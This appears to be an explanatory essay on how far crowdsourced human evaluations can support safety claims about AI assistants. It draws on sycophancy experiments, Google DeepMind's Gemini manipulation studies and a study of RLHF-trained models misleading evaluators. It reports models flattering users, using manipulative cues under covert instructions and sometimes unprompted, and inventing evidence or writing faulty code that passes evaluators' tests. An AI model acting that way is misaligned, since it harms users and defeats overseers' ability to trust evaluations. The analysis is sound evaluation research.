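# How valid are crowdsourced human evaluations of interactive AI assistants?

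## How crowd evaluations of AI assistants work, and what a safety claim asks of them

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that talks with people to answer questions, give advice, help with work or keep them company. In a crowd evaluation of an assistant, researchers recruit and pay participants through an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The participants talk to the assistant, read what it wrote to somebody else, or answer questions about themselves after using it. Researchers and developers use the responses to describe how the assistant behaves. A behavioural safety claim is a statement about how an assistant acts towards people or affects them, for example that it rarely manipulates its users. Whether a crowd evaluation can support such a claim depends a good deal on what the participants did and on exactly what the developer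 wants to claim.

### Why the tests involve people

Most safety tests of language models need no participants. A researcher writes a prompt, the model replies, and a person or a second language model (an "LLM judge") labels the reply acceptable or not. This works for slurs or instructions to build a weapon, where the text itself is harmful. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that it fails for what they call interaction harms, which arise from the exchange between a person and an assistant and can't be identified from a single output. Their examples are unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, social manipulation and over-reliance on a machine's judgement.

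Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons why testing replies to a fixed list of prompts can miss harm. First, the harm may lie in repetition or timing. If someone asks an assistant every evening whether they were right to quarrel with their sister, and gets a mild yes each time, each reply may pass inspection while the pattern still does damage. Ibrahim and colleagues call this compositional harm. They call a harm emergent when it appears only after several turns. For example, models talk about their own feelings disproportionately late in a conversation. Second, a fixed list of prompts treats all users as the same, although models adjust their replies to whoever seems to be asking. Third, the test can identify manipulative wording in a reply, but not whether it influenced the person who read it.

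This last reason makes people hard to replace. Researchers can deal with repetition and timing by running long conversations with a simulated user, a language model playing the human. Ibrahim and colleagues count such a test as interactive, whereas they define a study in which humans rate single replies as static. But simulated conversations can't show that a real person changed their mind. Ibrahim and colleagues do allow a cheap test for a model behaviour to replace an experiment with people, once earlier experiments have linked that behaviour to an effect on people.

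Although the argument shows that single-output tests miss interaction harms, it does not show that a paid session catches them. Ibrahim and colleagues' longest example is someone who relies on a companion chatbot for weeks or months, and they note that the available platforms mostly support single-session studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that research attention has shifted towards subtle manipulation, such as flattery and emotional exploitation, and that ethical concerns make it hard to test manipulation in realistic settings. An ethics board should be less willing to approve a study the closer it comes to reproducing the real harm.

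### What the researchers measure

A chat-and-rate study measures participants' opinions of an assistant after they have talked to it. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports one run at Prolific with 23,404 participants and 28 models. Each participant picked a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models, shown side by side. After at least three turns, the participant chose the better model or declared a tie on each of five dimensions, including "Trust, Ethics & Safety".

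A transcript study also collects opinions, but about conversations that other people had. *SimBench* (2025) describes DICES-990, a 2023 dataset in which 173 participants in the United States and India judged 990 conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The participants said whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason. Since many people can judge the same text, researchers can see where they disagree. Researchers can also recruit specialists, as they did for *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), where 27 doctors recruited through Prolific scored chatbot replies from safe to clearly harmful without knowing which model wrote each one. The user in those conversations was simulated, and each doctor saw only one message and the reply to it, so the doctors could not judge harm spread over many turns. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026),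 a project on spoken dialogue, avoids that problem by requiring raters to consider every turn.

In an impact study, researchers measure changes in participants' beliefs, decisions or wellbeing, so they don't need to ask whether the assistant seemed manipulative. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025), 233 participants worked through hypothetical financial and emotional dilemmas with either a neutral assistant or a manipulative one with a hidden aim. In the financial dilemmas, 62.3 per cent of those who talked to the basic manipulative version shifted towards harmful options, compared with 35.8 per cent of those who talked to the neutral one. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends this design to 10,101 participants and to beliefs as well as behaviour. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being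 on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a wellbeing trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, in which participants used a chatbot and filled in standard scales for loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

### From recruitment to result

A study of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with its user and flatter them, illustrates the whole process of a crowd evaluation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when people discuss a real quarrel with an assistant that takes their side. They recruited 1,713 people on Prolific and screened out 881 who could not recall a quarrel very similar to one of four described situations. The rest received $4 for a 20-minute survey.

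Each participant described the quarrel in a chat window inside the survey page and talked for eight rounds with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the participant's conduct as either justified or unjustified, assigned at random. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been, how willing they were to apologise or make amends, and how good the assistant's answers were. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception. They excluded 32 people who had failed an attention check, a question with a known right answer used to detect people who aren't reading, and analysed the remaining 800. Compared with participants who had talked to the disagreeing version, those who had talked to the agreeing version rated themselves about one point further in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the quarrel.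 A later version of the work, published in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments and 2,405 participants.

Other teams make different choices at almost every step. Many studies screen participants by approval rate, the platform's record of how often earlier researchers accepted their work. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) admitted only people with a rate above 99 per cent and at least 200 completed studies. This is a reasonable way to find reliable participants, but it also means that all of them are experienced study-takers. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day Google DeepMind study of assistants that adapt to the individual, gave candidates an intake survey that took a median of 26 minutes and turned away 82 whose answers were too sparse or too uniform.

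Pay is usually a flat fee. Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour. Some researchers add a bonus, but it may not reward the behavior being studied. Zheng and colleagues studied whether people accept an assistant's recommendation when it breaks a requirement they had been given, such as a delivery deadline. They paid £3 and told participants that careful answers would earn another £0.20, then paid the bonus to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks, whether or not they had noticed the mistakes. They did this deliberately, since the instructions never mentioned errors. The task was therefore not incentive-compatible, because nobody's pay depended on choosing as they would when buying something for themselves.

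The chat can be live or partly staged. Petrova and colleagues connected participants to working models, used a small language model to flag one-word answers and pasted text, and excluded anyone who received three warnings. Zheng and colleagues assembled the assistant's replies from prewritten paragraphs, which let them control where each mistake appeared but made the conversation less natural.

Researchers then exclude some participants from the analysis. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) recruited 1,045 people on Prolific, dropped 51 who did not finish and 26 who admitted using AI to complete the experiment, and analysed the remaining 968. The researchers had preregistered these rules, meaning they recorded them in advance so that they could not choose exclusions to suit the result. The rule on AI use removes AI-assisted responses only from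 people who admit to them.

### Comparative, absolute and causal claims

Developers can use crowd evaluation data to support claims of different strengths. The most modest is that model A is no worse than model B. Because both models face the same participants under the same conditions, errors that shift both scores equally don't affect the comparison. But noise in the scores can hide a real difference. If participants answer at random, for example, every pair of models looks equal, so A appears no worse than B even when it is. A developer therefore has to state beforehand how large a difference would count as worse, and show that the study could have detected it. Even then, the comparison doesn't establish whether either model is safe.

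An absolute claim states that a harm occurs in fewer than some share of conversations. Testing it requires a definition of the harm that raters can apply and many conversations that resemble real use. If researchers examine 800 independent conversations and find no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.37 per cent, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of plausible values given the data). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million. If each user had one conversation a week, that rate would mean about 2.6 million harmful conversations a week. The calculation also assumes that the raters would have recognised any harm that occurred.

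The causal claim is that using the assistant does not change people for the worse. To test it, researchers need to randomly assign people to use the assistant or join a comparison group. Otherwise, they can't tell whether chatbots made people lonely or lonely people sought out chatbots. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks while the other played word games. The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the groups, though the chatbot group reported a stronger desire for social contact after one week and after two.

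The meaning of a result depends on what the comparison group does. The word-game trial compares a chatbot with a harmless pastime. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that agreed with participants to one that disagreed, so the one-point gap in their live study may come from flattered participants growing surer of themselves, contradicted participants growing less sure, or both. The gap cannot show how sure either group would have been without an assistant.

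The choice of outcome matters just as much. In the month-long trial behind *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an assistant built to seek a relationship with its user lifted people's mood in the moment more than one built to avoid it, but brought no benefit to their longer-term wellbeing. A developer who reported only the mood scores could have claimed a success. To guard against this, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a template in which a causal claim should name the people and the task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period. The word-game result fits this template, but the claim "Our assistant is good for people" leaves out most of these details.

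### Four kinds of validity

The same guidelines use Shadish, Cook and Campbell's 2002 framework, which separates four questions about any such study, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. In the sycophancy experiments, participants rated the flattering assistant's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, although it left them less willing to make up after a quarrel than the disagreeing version did. A developer who used those ratings to measure safety would have wrongly chosen the flattering assistant.

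A study has internal validity if the assistant, and not something else, caused the difference between the groups. In the five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a daily session. This rule is common, but if one version of an assistant upset some people so much that they stopped coming back, the final questionnaire would leave them out, and that version could look harmless.

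External validity is whether a result holds for people, settings and lengths of use other than those studied. *RealityTest* (2026) asked Prolific participants what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and used their answers to test whether models admit to being one. The paper acknowledges that these participants were active internet users who chose the task and were paid by the hour. An assistant that admits to being an AI when these people ask may fail to do so when someone who is rarely online asks less directly.

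Statistical conclusion validity is whether the data are strong enough to support the effect, or absence of an effect, that researchers report. Cheng and colleagues planned their live study around 800 participants to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out people's scores are). With 400 people in each group and the conventional significance test, the study would detect a real difference that small only about three times in ten. Their main effects were far larger, so the study was still big enough to detect them. But if a developer ran the same study on a new assistant and found no significant difference, that result would not justify announcing that the assistant leaves people unchanged.

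## A worked case: testing a model for harmful manipulation on 10,101 people

In November 2025, Google DeepMind used a crowd evaluation to test whether its Gemini 3 Pro model could manipulate people, one of the risks it considered in deciding whether the model was safe to release. In March 2026, the company's researchers published a much larger version of the test in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with nine studies and 10,101 participants. The paper gives enough detail to show what this kind of test measures and how much a release decision can rely on it.

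### Attempts and effects

The researchers treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. A rational persuader offers facts and reasons and lets the other person weigh them, while a manipulator bypasses the other person's reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger or exploiting a bias. On this definition, attempted manipulation is harmful even if it fails, and if it succeeds it may also leave the person worse off.

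The studies therefore use two measures. Propensity is how often the model attempts manipulation, measured as the share of its responses containing at least one of eight manipulative cues. These include appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and maligning a group of outsiders. Efficacy is how often participants' beliefs or actions change, compared with those of people who never talked to the model. The researchers call this "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy because it includes changes brought about by good arguments as well as by manipulation.

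### What the participants did

The researchers used crowd-work platforms to recruit 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In each country, they ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

In the finance studies, participants believed they were trying out an AI investment platform. They divided a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a stable fund and a risky one, which gave the researchers a starting belief on a scale from 0 to 100. They discussed the choice with Gemini for at least five exchanges and then divided the money again. The researchers locked this second choice and asked participants whether they wanted to talk to a professional adviser about using the strategy for their own savings. Finally, participants received an extra bonus (£1 in the UK), which they could keep or stake on their strategy. The researchers told them that a replay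 of past market data would double, return or halve the stake. In fact there was no replay, and the researchers had invented both funds.

The policy studies followed the same pattern. Each participant rated their support for one of three national policies. In India, for example, one policy would replace farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. After the chat and the second rating, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus ($3 in the US, ₹180 in India) to a non-profit that shared their final view. The non-profits were fictitious too, and participants had to stay in the browser window so that they couldn't look the non-profits up.

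In the health studies, participants picked a concern such as sleep and rated two invented supplements, one more powerful and the other less risky. Later they could ask to consult a health adviser or trade some of their bonus for a few days' supply. All the studies ended by debriefing participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three arms. Under explicit steering, hidden instructions gave the model a covert goal, such as winning the participant over to the risky fund, and told it to use specific manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, the researchers gave the model a covert goal but did not tell it to use the cues, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Participants in the third arm read six cards, which also favoured one side, instead of interacting with the model.

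None of the human participants talked to Gemini in its most ordinary role, as a helpful assistant with no hidden goal.

### More manipulation, much the same influence

In the policy studies, an LLM judge found manipulative cues in 30.3 per cent of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. So the model sometimes used these tactics without being told to, at least when it had a side to argue for.

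The percentages are rough. The judge was right on 94.8 per cent of clear examples that university experts had labelled, but it agreed with human raters on only 57.3 per cent of a harder set, built from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts who reviewed a few of the hard cases agreed with the judge slightly more than with lay raters. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the same judge scored both arms, and labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than three to one.

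That gap did not appear in the participants' outcomes. In the policy studies, about 40 per cent of people signed the petition under explicit steering and 39 per cent under non-explicit steering, compared with 34 per cent of those who read cards. The two steered groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three domains, they differed in three of the 12 comparisons, one in finance and two in health. Whether extra cues explain those three differences is unknown, because the researchers validated the judge and counted cues only on policy conversations.

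The researchers also checked whether particular cues correlated with belief change. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning outsiders and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with what participants did afterwards. These are only correlations. If the model appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, those appeals would look ineffective even if they worked.

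The DeepMind researchers looked for a dependable link between how often the model used manipulative cues and how much it influenced people, but found none. Ibrahim and colleagues require such a link before a cheap test can replace an experiment, so by their standard developers can't avoid the expense of recruiting people by counting cues instead. A developer who halved the rate of manipulative cues could fairly say that the model attempts manipulation less often, but not that it influences fewer people.

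### The size of the effect depends on the cards

The researchers report efficacy as odds ratios. Among the finance participants who already leaned towards the fund that the model or cards promoted, 316 of those who talked to the explicitly steered model strengthened their view and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. Of those who read cards, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.76, where 1 would mean no difference. The effect was large, but the percentage who strengthened their view was about three times as high after the chat (49 per cent) as after the cards (17 per cent), not five times.

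A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Participants who started on the other side of the midpoint counted as flipped if they crossed it.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
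| Petition signed or adviser requested | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Bonus money committed | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

*Odds ratios compared with the cards: explicit steering first, non-explicit steering second. An asterisk means that the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 1.*

Beliefs changed more than actions did. In finance, 62 per cent of people staked some of their bonus after talking to the explicitly steered model, compared with 52 per cent after the cards.

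In one health result, the cards outperformed the model. Under non-explicit steering, 50 per cent of those who already leaned towards the promoted supplement strengthened their preference, compared with 58 per cent of those who read cards. The model may have conversed poorly on this subject. Participants in that arm rated it 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, against 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suggest that its safety training on health made it stick closely to the text it had been given. They also point out that the health cards were focus-group reviews, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' views on the finance cards.

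This second explanation affects how to read the whole table. Under explicit steering, 49 per cent of the relevant participants strengthened their view in finance and 59 per cent in health. Yet the odds ratio is 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health, because the cards strengthened the views of 17 per cent in finance and 58 per cent in health. A developer could lower the odds ratio, and make a model look safer, by writing better cards.

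Outcomes differed by country on every measure in every domain. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to sign up for something or commit money, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often. These tests pooled all three arms, including the one in which people only read cards, so they show that the national samples behaved differently but not whether Gemini's added influence was larger or smaller in India. People in India may, for example, have felt differently about petitions or the size of the bonus. The researchers' advice to test a model in each place where people will use it is still sensible, because a result from Britain may not hold in India.

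### The release decision rested on 610 people

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for severe risks, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could become dangerous without extra safeguards. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The company also sets an alert threshold, meant to warn that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment.

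Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied these rules four months before the nine studies came out. Its evidence on efficacy came from 610 people in the UK recruited through Prolific. Of these, 421 were in the adversarial condition, where a model had instructions to persuade them and manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the cards on most measures, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

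Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in simulated conversations where its only instruction was to help the user decide. This had little effect on the company's verdict, because it relies mainly on efficacy to judge whether a model is near the critical level for harmful manipulation. It concluded that the results were not close to the alert threshold and that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. The model had not reached the critical levels for other risks either, so the company considered it acceptable to deploy.

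The report's manipulation section doesn't give the alert threshold, so an outsider can't check how far below it the model fell. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is also weak evidence. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the study would have had only a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of nearly ten percentage points in an outcome that about half of them showed, and it could easily have missed a smaller increase. If the company made the same comparison with every new model, several undetected increases could add up, and only a comparison with a fixed threshold would reveal them.

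### How later Gemini reports used the test

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports the manipulation test in a single table entry. The highest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. The card gives no sample size, topic, country or confidence interval. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that the company had run its framework tests but published only a quick summary.

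If the company expresses its threshold as an odds ratio, that threshold must be higher than 3.6. A month later, the larger study reported 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance. The two numbers may come from different topics and participants, so 4.76 doesn't prove that the model had crossed the threshold. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it had, because the threshold hasn't been published.

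The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still labels the manipulation level exploratory. Under the framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, which usually involves safeguards. If it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from that level, it may change the threshold instead. The April version also introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not manipulation.

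Google DeepMind doesn't run the full set of tests on every model. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is less capable. That is reasonable if more capable models are more persuasive, but the nine-study paper cites work by Hackenburg and colleagues in which model scale was not one of the main drivers of persuasion.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) used a similar argument for its Gemini 3.5 audio models, citing tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The audio models translate and transcribe speech, so manipulation is hardly the main concern. The argument would be much weaker for a talking companion, because the published studies involved only typed conversation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about 14 pages on harmful manipulation, including a section on independent testing,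 compared with about three in the report on Gemini 3 Pro.

### Which claim the nine studies support

The studies support a fairly narrow claim. Paid participants in three countries had one conversation with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. On policy and investment questions, they were more likely to move towards that side than people who read six one-sided cards. Some were also more willing to sign a petition or stake a small bonus. On health questions, the model had little or no advantage over the cards.

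This claim is about what the model can do when someone sets it up to persuade, so it is relevant to misuse, such as a company hiding a sales target in its chatbot's instructions. But the studies don't show that manipulation caused the changes, because the cards differed from the conversations in too many ways, and the participants who encountered more manipulation in the policy studies were not noticeably more influenced.

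The results may overstate or understate the danger. Participants had never heard of the funds or supplements and couldn't look anything up, which probably made them easier to sway than someone choosing a real pension. But they talked to the model only once and, as the researchers acknowledge, it did not use highly personalised techniques to exploit individual vulnerabilities. The researchers also say they did not study mental health, companionship or romance. Nobody suffered real harm, and participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so the studies didn't measure whether any change lasted.

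The company is a little more confident than this in its public account. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, presents the materials as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but adds that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. King also says that this research did not cover dangerous topics such as terrorism, which the company tests separately. An outside test, FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, suggests that propensity varies with the topic, though it measured only attempts at persuasion. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models made such attempts almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial subjects, and less often on plainly harmful ones.

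The nine studies did not test whether Gemini rarely manipulates people who ask it for help, the claim that would matter most to an ordinary user. The nearest evidence in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* comes from conversations with simulated users. When the model was instructed only to help the user reach a decision, the judge found manipulative cues in 1.9 per cent of its responses, compared with 22.3 per cent when it had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate.

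## What participants can judge about an assistant and what they cannot

Google DeepMind's manipulation studies measured what people believed and did after talking to Gemini. Most crowd evaluations are cheaper because researchers only ask participants what they thought of the assistant. Careless raters can spoil the results, but a developer may learn little about safety even from careful, honest answers. The form of the question affects which faults people notice, and people can approve of an assistant that is misleading them.

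### How the form of the question changes the result

A comparison from before ChatGPT shows how much the method of collecting ratings matters. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried five ways of collecting crowd ratings of BlenderBot, a family of chatbots far weaker than today's. They compared the main model with three variants: one that was identical but allowed to give short replies, one about a thirtieth of the size, and one with no training on dialogue.

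| What participants did | Against the bot with shorter replies | Against the smaller bot | Against the bot without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted, choosing between two bots' replies at every turn | 74 | 49 | 93 |
| Read two finished chats between a person and a bot, then chose a bot | 77 | 56 | 70 |
| Read two chats in which each bot talked to itself, then chose a bot | 82 | 55 | 66 |
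| Chatted with one bot, rating each reply | 55 | 59 | 64 |
| Chatted with one bot, rating it at the end | 58 | 60 | 71 |

*How often the main model won, in per cent, when the question was which bot participants would prefer in a long conversation. A figure of 50 would be a tie.*

Participants who saw long and short replies side by side strongly favoured the longer ones, while those who rated one bot at a time hardly distinguished between the two. Asked which bot sounded more human, people who chose between replies as they chatted preferred the dialogue-trained bot to one without dialogue training in 93 per cent of conversations. People who read finished chats preferred it only 54 per cent of the time. Smith and colleagues suspect that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation but easy for a reader to miss. Taking part in the conversation was not enough to produce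 such a clear preference, since the trained bot came out ahead only 62 per cent of the time when people chatted with one bot and rated each reply by itself.

A safety question could have the same problem, though none of these questions was about safety. A developer who wanted to show that a new assistant was no worse than the old one could get similar scores just by having people rate each assistant separately.

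Scores given at the end of a chat also tracked participants' ratings of later replies more closely than their ratings of earlier ones, so a harmful remark near the start may have less effect on the final score. These scores were the least repeatable when the researchers split the data into blocks of equal working time, largely because each conversation yields only one. Ratings of single bots shifted with the day on which the researchers collected them, so Smith and colleagues tested all four bots at once. If a developer's safety score differs from last year's, the difference may come from a change in raters.

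### What agreement between raters means

Researchers often defend their ratings by showing that the raters agreed with one another. Suppose two people label ten chatbot replies safe or unsafe. They agree on eight, labelling seven safe and one unsafe, and each labels a different one of the other two unsafe. Because most of their labels are "safe", they would often agree even if they labelled at random in the same proportions.

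Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance agreement. The two raters gave 20 labels, 16 safe and four unsafe. Two labels drawn at random from these would differ about 34 per cent of the time, but the raters differed on 20 per cent of the replies. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.34, or about 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Now suppose each person flags only one reply, and they pick different ones. They still agree on eight out of ten, but alpha falls to about −0.06, slightly worse than chance. This is a real risk in safety work because serious harms are rare, so raters can agree on nearly all replies while disagreeing on every reply that may be harmful.

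*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant supports its user's ability to run their own life, a subject on which people might well differ. It covers six behaviours, such as correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, starts each reply at ten points and deducts some for each fault on a list. To measure agreement, the researchers had 468 Prolific workers assess 900 of the replies, about five people to a reply, using materials as close as possible to the judge's.

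The judge predicted what the group would say better than a typical participant did. Its agreement with the human average was 0.583, compared with 0.320 between each person and the average of the others.

A judge can match the participants' average rating and still be wrong, because averaging cancels the errors that differ from person to person but keeps the ones they share. Suppose a reply deserves a 4, but its warm tone leads people to overrate it, and five participants give it 5, 9, 7, 8 and 6, for an average of 7. A judge with the same bias but more consistent ratings also gives it a 7. That rating is closer to the average than those of four of the five participants, but it is three points too high.

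When Sturgeon and colleagues reviewed cases where the judge and the participants disagreed, they tended to side with the judge. They suggest that participants may have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on it. This is plausible, but the researchers also wrote the list of faults, so they would be expected to usually agree with a model applying it. They don't treat the participants' judgments as ground truth, and they recommend recruiting specialists, such as teachers for the "Encourage Learning" behaviour.

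Some of the disagreement may not be error. An assistant loses points on the test if it agrees to be the user's boyfriend or financial adviser, but the researchers accept that some people would see nothing wrong with that. A participant who gives such a reply full marks may still have understood it.

In one evaluation, a student asks for help with a statistics problem but asks not to be given the explanation directly. A reply that asked guiding questions scored ten, and one that explained the answer scored zero. Even a teacher can judge only which reply is more likely to help, and finding out whether the student learned anything requires testing the student.

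### Looking safe and being safe

In *MASCOT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked participants directly about safety. MASCOT is a companion system in which several AI characters, each with its own personality, discuss a user's troubles. Twenty people recruited through Prolific each compared ten pairs of conversations, one from MASCOT and one from a simpler system. They also rated on a five-point scale whether a conversation "avoids advice or language that could reasonably cause harm".

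Two participants judged each comparison, which gave the researchers two sets of ratings. MASCOT led the simpler system on safety by 0.08 points in one set (4.20 to 4.12) and by 0.36 in the other (3.98 to 3.62). Neither lead was statistically significant. With about 50 ratings per system in each set, the study was likely to detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation.

The two sets of ratings also differed on helpfulness. MASCOT led clearly in the first, by 0.56 points, and trailed by 0.08 in the second. A developer who had collected only one rating per conversation could have reported either result. Participants had a much clearer preference for which conversation was better overall, choosing MASCOT's in 151 of 200 judgements. People can therefore strongly prefer one assistant without giving a developer firm evidence that it is safer.

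A larger sample would make the safety scores more precise, but they would still measure perceived safety, meaning how harmless a conversation looks to a reader. Participants were told to imagine themselves as the person seeking help, but they weren't in distress, they didn't act on the advice, and a language model had written the user's lines. Wang and colleagues say that their evaluation does not aim to establish safety directly. They also name risks that a reader could hardly spot in a transcript. For instance, a group of friendly characters might make a user more dependent, or conflicting advice from several of them might upset someone vulnerable, even if every line of the conversation deserved five out of five.

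### Careful people who approve wrong answers

To find out how often people miss a fault, researchers need tasks where they already know the right answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kind of answer people approve of, makes the model right more often or only more convincing.

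For the first task, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelance platform Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

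After the training, the share of the models' answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but the share that were correct barely increased. The main measure was the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right.

| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
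| Reading, votes from a public arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators made a serious effort. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models had become better at inventing evidence, arguing consistently for a wrong answer, and writing faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

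Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the training half of this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found from the code that the software cut the reading passages very short before giving them to the model. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, the program that scored answers during training, received none of the passage. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and instead learned to give answers that sounded right. When they repeated one of the reading set-ups with the full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training.

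The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They argue that this experiment exaggerates how far ordinary training has that effect, and they are probably right. But they didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and the flaw they found doesn't explain why those evaluators accepted wrong answers. Motivated evaluators accepted between 48 and 70 per cent of the models' wrong answers after the disputed training, and 30 to 47 per cent even before it.

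The time limit surely contributed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three minutes. They would have done better with an hour, but participants in crowd evaluations rarely get that long to check one answer. Errors of this kind always make the assistant look better than it is.

### People who prefer the flatterer

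Evaluators in the reading task at least wanted to find the model's mistakes. Someone asking for advice about a quarrel may be hoping to hear that they did nothing wrong, and models tend to say so. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one example from their work, described by the technology news site The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

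Besides their live study of people discussing their own quarrels, Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment with 804 participants and four real disputes from Reddit. In each dispute, Reddit users had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. Those who read the flattering reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about one and a half points less willing to make amends, than those who read the other reply.

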